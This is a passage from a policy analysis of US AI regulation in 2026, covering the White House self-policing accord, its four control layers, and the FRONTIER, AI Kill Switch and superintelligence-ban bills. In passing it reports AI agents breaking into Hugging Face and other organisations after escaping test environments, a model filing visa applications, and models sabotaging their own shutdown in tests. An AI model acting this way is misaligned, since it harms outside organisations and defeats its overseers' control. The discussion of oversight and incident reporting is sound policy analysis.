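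They also disagree about state law. Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up the states, and the administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Open Markets Institute thinks blocking state regulation is what favours industry. When House Republicans proposed their ten-year freeze in 2025, the institute's *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* called it a "democracy-free decade". In August 2026 the institute's media centre accused the FTC of trying to shield AI companies from state oversight.

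The left also does not share Sacks's faith in open models as a remedy. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. It favors rules made in advance over antitrust cases brought after the damage is done. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and also promote competition, so that the same officials would have to consider both.

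Stigler would have worried that the industry could capture that agency, as airlines captured their board, and that the agency would have more power to abuse. A supporter could reply that the companies already have plenty of influence over the government without such an agency. Left-leaning antimonopoly groups told Axios that Trump had dropped any pretence of taking on Big Tech and was making deals with its executives instead.

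### What the accused can say

The labs can point out that they are asking for rules that would bind them. According to Hot Air's summary, the principles Amodei published in November would let the government block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and even stop a company from training it or using it internally. A company that only wanted to inconvenience its rivals could have asked for rules much less dangerous to its own business.

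This reply is good but incomplete. A company may accept a burden if it hurts rivals more, or if the company expects friendly people to run the agency. Hot Air makes the second argument, claiming that Anthropic's associates control the whole network of institutions the plan would rely on. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report, which is hard to reconcile with "control".

The timing slightly weakens the charge against Amodei. He asked Congress for testing and auditing in July 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company with far less of a lead to protect. But it was already trying to build frontier models, so a rule that kept the number of competitors small might have appealed to it.

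The critics also have financial interests in AI. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks held 708 technology investments, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers to work on AI policy. Andreessen's firm also invests heavily in AI. Meta, which has released many open-weight models, spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

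The industry has also funded both sides of the election fight over AI. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. It is harder to see the labs as working together on a single scheme when the president of one has paid to defeat politicians whom another supports.

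None of this refutes Sacks. If an interest in the outcome disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify Sacks, Amodei and nearly everyone else who knows much about the business.

### How much a motive proves

A warning from someone who profits by giving it deserves less weight. How much less depends on whether he would have given it anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that a senator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent before hearing Amodei. If she thinks he would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, she should stay at 5 percent. If she thinks he is three times as likely to issue it when the danger is real, she should move to about 14 percent. His self-interest gives her no reason to go below 5 percent in either case. Sacks can persuade her to disregard Amodei's word, but he would need evidence about AI to show that it is safe.

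She also has evidence that does not depend on Amodei's word. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, published its own forensic account, and OpenAI had to admit that its agents were responsible, which made it look less able to control them. A strategy of regulatory capture does not explain the break-in, though neither account shows that extinction is likely.

Gündüz, a Turkish competition-law consultant, makes a more relevant argument about the rules in *İnsanlık namına yavaşlıyormuş gibi yapmak*. He allows that the labs' fears may be sincere, but argues that if three companies that spend billions on training jointly define a "safe" model, choose the tests and set the threshold for release, their standard will naturally become a barrier to newcomers. That could happen even with the best intentions, and a greedy company could equally propose a rule that protected everybody.

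American coal regulation reflected both a real harm and industry self-interest. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, which led regulators to demand expensive scrubbers on new coal power plants, even those that burned cleaner western coal. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air. Eastern mining interests wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal, even though switching would have cut pollution more cheaply. The sulphur was harmful regardless of who was lobbying, but that harm alone did not justify the scrubber requirement, which the mining interests had bent in their own favour.

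## Self-policing under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to control their own frontier models, check that the controls work, and have outsiders check them too. Speaking to reporters, Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

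### Who wrote it and who signed

The accord was Mark Zuckerberg's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation that began when he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about what the executives should offer Trump, and he circulated a draft before the executives' lunch at the White House. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

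The head of one frontier lab drafted the government's main safety policy for frontier labs, with help from the man who sold the labs their chips. Sacks's complaint about companies writing their own rules fits this policy at least as well as it fits Amodei's plan, although these rules are too light to keep any competitor out of the market.

Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, along with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives from Palantir, a defence software company, also did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

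Microsoft and Amazon are notable non-signatories, since both train their own large models and signed Biden's commitments in 2023. Their reasons for not signing this time are unclear. The signatories wrote that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have strong controls, but they could promise this only for themselves, and no Chinese developer has joined them.

### The four layers

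The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The outlet is conservative and favors the accord.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises that its models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the July attack on Hugging Face and similar break-ins. This layer is broader than Trump's June order, but the listed dangers do not include recursive self-improvement.

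The second layer is an internal team that checks the first. If engineers install an alarm to sound when an AI agent contacts an outside computer, this team tests the alarm and makes sure somebody repairs it if it fails.

The third layer is "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The accord doesn't require the auditor to ask whether the lab's thresholds are sensible. If a lab sets its alarm to sound once an agent has contacted 1,000 outside computers, and it sounds at 1,000 when tested, the auditor can report that it operates as intended. An agent that broke into ten hospitals would not set it off.

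The fourth is a committee of independent directors. It receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Boards already have similar committees for financial audits. A director who reads that the alarm failed its last three tests can no longer claim ignorance, which may be the accord's most practical effect. But directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of those votes.

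The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could expose them to more antitrust suits.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The accord contains no penalties, no enforcement mechanism and no deadline for setting up the four layers. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it also does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so two labs could both pass their audits after very different tests.

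Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. A company that publicly broke its commitments might still face legal action under consumer protection law, as it might for breaking any promise to the public.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", which does not commit them to supporting a bill. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets this wording as no support for legislating now. The signatories also wrote that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required them to.

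### The accord beside the embedded evaluators

Anthropic signed the accord less than three weeks after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, while it was setting up its arrangement with METR. The accord and the METR arrangement overlap, but they give an outsider different jobs.

| Point | The accord | Embedded evaluators on METR's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's question | Do the company's controls work as intended? | How dangerous are the models, and is the company keeping its promises? |
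| Access | Open | Close to an employee's, with exceptions such as customer data and model architecture |
| Time on site | Open | Continuous |
| Who chooses the outsider | Open, so presumably the company | The company |
| Who learns the findings | A committee of the board | The public as well, after limited redactions |
| Response to a bad finding | The committee must see that the company fixes it | METR can publish it |
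| Power to stop a model | None for the outsider | None for the outsider |
| Effect on the pace of development | None | Could help labs verify a later agreement to slow down |

The words "auditor or evaluator" cover very different arrangements. Anthropic could satisfy the clause with METR's six people in its offices, while another company could satisfy it by hiring a consulting firm for two weeks a year and keeping the report confidential.

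The accord has two advantages over the evaluator plan. First, it requires a board committee to get problems fixed, whereas METR has nobody inside Anthropic whose job is to act on its findings. Second, it covers companies that had promised less. Musk had promised no evaluators at xAI, so his agreement to the third layer was a new commitment.

On the day of the accord, Amodei said at the White House that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", and two months later he asked for a federal law.

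### The Super Intelligence Force

After the lunch Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and he suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and he leads it with three others:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
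- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, which is useful experience for overseeing a largely self-regulated industry. Kupor spent years as a senior partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, one of the main funders of the campaign against strict AI regulation.

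The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this started the 120-day clock, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. Clayton's remit, quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, includes preparing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

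Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. The group has no legal powers, but it could ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, list the members of its board committee and say when the first audit will finish. If the group published the answers, outsiders would at least know which companies had taken any of these steps.

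#### The risk report

At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, the President's council of science advisers. It will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third could include loss of control.

PCAST is an odd choice to describe the risks the accord is supposed to control. Sacks, its co-chair, thinks the labs exaggerate the danger, and Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord and signed it for Meta, is a member. The council's members do understand the industry, and Trump would find it hard to dismiss a warning from Sacks as scaremongering. But a reassuring report from PCAST would not convince many people who were already worried.

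By early December, neither PCAST's report nor the Force's seems to have come out. So far the Force has only a charter, a working group and some plans.

#### Reporting incidents

Michael is building a system for labs to report problems to the government. It should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. In the week of the first meeting, the Force's leaders announced that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

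The threat is weaker than it sounds. In the accord, the six companies promised to detect and fix problems, but not to report them to the government. The Force cannot fine anyone, and neither the FTC's lawsuits nor the Commerce Department's export controls were designed to punish a lab for reporting late. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days.

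Aviation offers a less punitive model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. Pilots have filed more than a million reports, many about errors nobody else would have noticed. AI labs make similar errors, and they may report fewer of them to an official whose department has been in a contract dispute with one of the labs.

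Prosecutors may add some pressure on labs to follow the accord. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November and made it the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists among the task force's duties guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors already consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company. If they came to expect the accord's four layers in such programmes, a lab that skipped them would be taking a legal risk. This is only a possibility for now, and the task force must also advise on promoting AI "without burdensome regulation".

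### The case for self-policing

Defenders of self-policing can first point to its speed. Zuckerberg went from a dinner conversation to a signed agreement in about a week. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. A company can change an internal control in an afternoon when its engineers find a new kind of failure, while an agency would have to propose a rule, collect comments and perhaps defend the rule in court.

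Expertise is another good argument for self-policing. The people who trained a model know far more about its weaknesses than an official who first sees it a month before release. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies need to develop better safety methods as well as better models.

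Under a voluntary accord, a start-up can also train its first large model without a licence, an expensive audit or any obligation to the six signatories. This should appeal to anyone who fears that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition.

A voluntary standard can become law once people know it works, as happened with American electrical safety. Insurers, engineers and electricians published the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and states and cities later wrote it into their building laws. Zuckerberg made a similar argument outside the White House, calling the accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to".

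These last two arguments are in tension. If Congress eventually turns the accord's standards into law, newcomers will have to obey rules that the established companies wrote at their regular meetings. The accord would then have only delayed the barrier to entry. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small developers, but they could include the same exemption in a law passed now.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for the accord's defenders. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. It grades the plants and reports bad results to the chief executives. The companies pay attention because one serious accident could turn the public against all of them, and because insurers take the grades into account. Safety at American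 plants improved greatly over the following decades.

But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants helped INPO. Executives who ignored their fellow operators knew that the government might step in. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years without getting the owner to fix it. After the Commission shut the plant down, INPO issued a harsh report on the owner's management, and the company's president resigned.

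According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. As head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he oversaw one such organisation, the stockbrokers' Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is the model for Bessent's proposed AI regulator. The authority can fine its members or expel them from the business. Federal law makes most brokers join, and the commission has to approve the authority's rules. Without a similar law, an AI version would have no power over Microsoft or Amazon, or over a member that decided to leave.

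### The critics

After the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. Representative Lori Trahan already had an alternative, the FRONTIER Act. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring say the bill shares many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. But the bill would require assessors to be licensed, so a company could not simply choose a sympathetic but unqualified one.

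Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, objects mainly that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, went further and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

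Some academics were also critical. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the government should trust the labs so much after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the danger. Some of the accord's measures may also change nothing, since Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking them or had previously promised to.

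### How earlier promises fared

Khan's claim of "proven failure" can be tested, because the labs have been making voluntary promises since 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed Biden's eight commitments, using a detailed checklist that gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little above half, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft.

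The zeros may be less bad than they look, because the method counts silence as failure and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. The scores measure how much outsiders can confirm, which is a fair test of a promise meant to earn public trust but is different from how safe a company is. OpenAI, for example, had the best score, and its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

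AI companies have also kept some promises late or not at all. Google had promised to report on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety information weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing the safety framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul, and published it that August. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The following year, after OpenAI had dissolved the team doing this research, Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power.

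OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A company could do the same in America without breaking the accord, since the signatories promised to identify and fix problems but not to report them to anyone outside the company.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, a lab known for emphasizing safety, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind them. It removed that promise from its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

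This fits Amodei's argument that a lab gains little by stopping alone, but it also shows a weakness in the accord. Anthropic was able to rewrite its promise instead of breaking it, and any of the six signatories can do the same. Even a perfect auditor would then find the company in full compliance with the new version.

In its favour, Anthropic changed the policy openly, and it later delayed its next model without any pledge that forced it to.

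#### Promises the labs kept

"Proven failure" is too strong a description of the whole record. The labs have kept giving the government's testing centre early access to their models, although nobody could make them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its own policy required, at some cost and inconvenience. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within about five weeks of Amodei's promise.

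OpenAI has also begun to act on Altman's matching promise. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's widely read AI newsletter, refers to the company's new "somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests that they have less access than METR, but a few weeks earlier OpenAI had not even presented a plan.

The labs have mostly kept their promises to allow outside scrutiny, publish documents or add safeguards to products they still intended to sell. They have been less reliable about promises that could make them fall behind competitors. The accord asks for the first kind, so the six companies may well keep much of it. The public would then get somewhat better-run labs, but no assurance that any of them would stop work if that would put it at a disadvantage.

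AI companies sometimes hold back models voluntarily. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Later that autumn, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The accord gave neither auditors nor Clayton's working group a say in either decision.

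## Congress between binding audits, shutdown powers and a ban

Many members of Congress want the government to be able to stop a lab from training or releasing a dangerous model, but they disagree about how it should use that power. Most would let the labs keep building more capable models, subject to audits, reporting requirements and emergency orders. A smaller group would ban the most dangerous kind of AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written rules. None of their bills had become law by early December.

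### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says June, probably because the pair released a 269-page discussion draft that month. The bill turns one part of that draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

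The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about critical safety incidents |
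| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; report every three months on risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Retain an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, who reports at least every six months |

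The auditor, much like the accord's, checks whether a company follows its own framework. The assessor must judge whether the framework is good enough, for example whether an alarm set to sound at 1,000 outside computers should sound sooner. The assessor also sends each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first.

The assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of 10 lives. It would pass if the assessor also expected it to help develop medicines that save 500 people. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have data from clinical trials, while an assessor would have to guess both numbers. The method also works poorly for extinction risks, because no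 number of new medicines would make up for extinction.

Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it happened. Such incidents include the theft of a model's parameters, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Fines would run up to $1 million a day for each violation.

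The audits would start slowly. A large developer would have a year after the law was enacted to hire its first auditor, and a very large one would have a year from the day the Commerce Department licensed the first available assessor. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, the first assessor's report might not arrive until well into 2028, whereas Amodei feared that a giant botnet could appear within 6 to 12 months of his warning.

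#### Emergency orders

The bill sets no waiting period for its strongest power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
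2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A lab might worry about giving this power to the department that put export controls on Anthropic. The lab could challenge a final order in court, but while a provisional order was in force, the courts could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The lab could therefore lose six weeks of work to a mistaken or spiteful order.

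The sponsors can reasonably reply that the bill would also limit what officials can already do. An emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer improvise with export controls for that purpose, but they could still use them for another stated reason, such as keeping technology from China. Courts often defer to the government on national security.

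*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which gives a Secretary little help in deciding how near a risk must be to count as imminent. The bill uses the same casualty and property damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft.

People who want stricter rules object to the computing threshold because Commerce officials may raise it above 10^26 operations but may not lower it. If engineers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, its developer could escape the law until Congress changed the number.

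### Whether states may go further

Obernolte and Trahan stopped working together and may have fallen out over preemption. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the three-year override of state laws in their June draft, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported at the time.

The July bill narrowed the limits on state power to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an internet forum, counts this change among the signs of serious work since June. But the July clause has no expiry date, so states would permanently lose power over these subjects.

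States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also sign up to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The effect on existing state laws is less clear. The clause would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could dispute whether a duty that predates the bill is new.

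Obernolte wants a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The best argument for his view is that a company trains a model once and sells it in every state. If three states each demanded a different audit of the same training run, safety engineers might spend weeks writing three versions of the same report. A catastrophe would also cross state borders, so preventing one is a natural job for the federal government.

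In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and make companies disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He still could, but the state-law clause gives up much of the uniformity he wanted.

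If a state required incident reports within 24 hours, the July bill would replace that deadline with the federal 72 hours, while Trahan's revision would let the state keep it. Either version would override a 15-day deadline, which is what California normally allows. A 24-hour deadline that applied only when somebody had been hurt would be a harder case, because it would be stricter than the federal rule on timing but looser on which incidents count. A court might have to decide whether the state could keep it.

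The revision would therefore bring back part of the patchwork of state laws. Supporters can answer that many federal environmental laws set a minimum that states may exceed, and that Congress has been much slower than the states to act on AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. They wanted companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the government to be able to order them to do so. In a statement published by Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared such controls to brakes, which he argued allow cars to go fast.

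The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from cutting off a single user to a full shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider and could go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

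#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran cited the July attack as an example of the danger they had in mind, but OpenAI could have fairly argued that their bill did not apply to it.

The bill applies to businesses that offer a powerful AI system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI itself would easily qualify because of the models behind ChatGPT.

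It is a little less clear whether the bill covers the models involved in the attack. The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, whether or not they are on sale. Some of the models were unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that it was neither selling them nor giving customers access. That argument would probably fail because OpenAI has other products on the market. The bill would not cover a lab that had built a dangerous model but never sold anything.

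The agents' behaviour also seems to fit the bill's definition of a covered incident. The definition includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. An incident can also qualify by killing ten people or causing $100 million in damage, which the agents did not do, but a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum amount of harm.

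The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which excludes agents loose on the internet, but it does not define "other structured testing". The attack began while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so the company could argue that the whole episode happened during structured testing. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the attack, and Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown.

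The government could reply that the test did not extend beyond the controlled environment, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. This reading is more sensible, but a company facing large fines would have a strong incentive to argue for the other reading.

The same question would come up often. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models got from test environments into real organisations' systems, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a test setup error. The exemption could therefore leave most of the best-known breaches of 2026 outside a bill about AI systems that escape control.

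The sponsors probably did not foresee this. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' part in it.

The bill exempts tests for a sound reason. Researchers sometimes try to get a model to sabotage its own shutdown, and labs might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every time the model did so. Lieu plans to push the bill again in the new Congress, and he could fix the problem by exempting only tests that stay inside a controlled environment.

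Even a corrected bill would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did not notice it at the time, so nobody would have known to order the agent shut down. The bill would be more useful against a system that was still running when someone raised the alarm.

The FRONTIER Act would do better on reporting. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours of realising what its agents had done. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the incident did not qualify.

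### Government testing and the Senate

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the main Senate bill on testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to submit them to the programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

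Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency at the 2023 hearing but later changed his approach. His bill with Blumenthal still avoids one form of capture, because officials would do the testing and a lab could not choose a friendly assessor. But the government would need enough skilled testers to keep up, or models would sit in a queue. Testing before sale would also come too late for a case like Hugging Face, in which models did damage while their developer was still testing them.

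Senate talks involving John Thune, the Republican majority leader, stalled in September. He largely controls which bills reach the floor, so a bipartisan bill without his support had little chance that autumn. The same month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

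### The proposal for a ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar think audits and shutdown powers concede too much. Sanders says the driver of a car heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September, changing the central definition in between. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The later version covers an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to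 Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

The change matters because the first definition might have covered a system that matched a competent office worker at most tasks, and the labs may be close to building one. The second definition describes a system that is further off.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar particularly wants to stop recursive self-improvement.

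#### How the pause would end

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but the pause on other advanced AI would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, a company would have to submit its plans before developing an advanced model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public.

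These conditions depend more on the government than on the labs. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm a secretary, and officials would have to write rules that survived in court. A president could prolong the pause by being slow to appoint anyone, or end it by rushing through weak rules. Trump would be more likely to rush the rules.

People who violated or tried to evade the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. A court could dissolve companies that did so, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

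#### Supporters on both sides

The bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz said the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

A ban also appeals to part of the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Axios reports that Bannon and Sanders agree on data centres, but that is not an endorsement of the Sanders–Casar bill, and populists who dislike the technology companies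 may still reject a new federal department.

#### Objections to the ban

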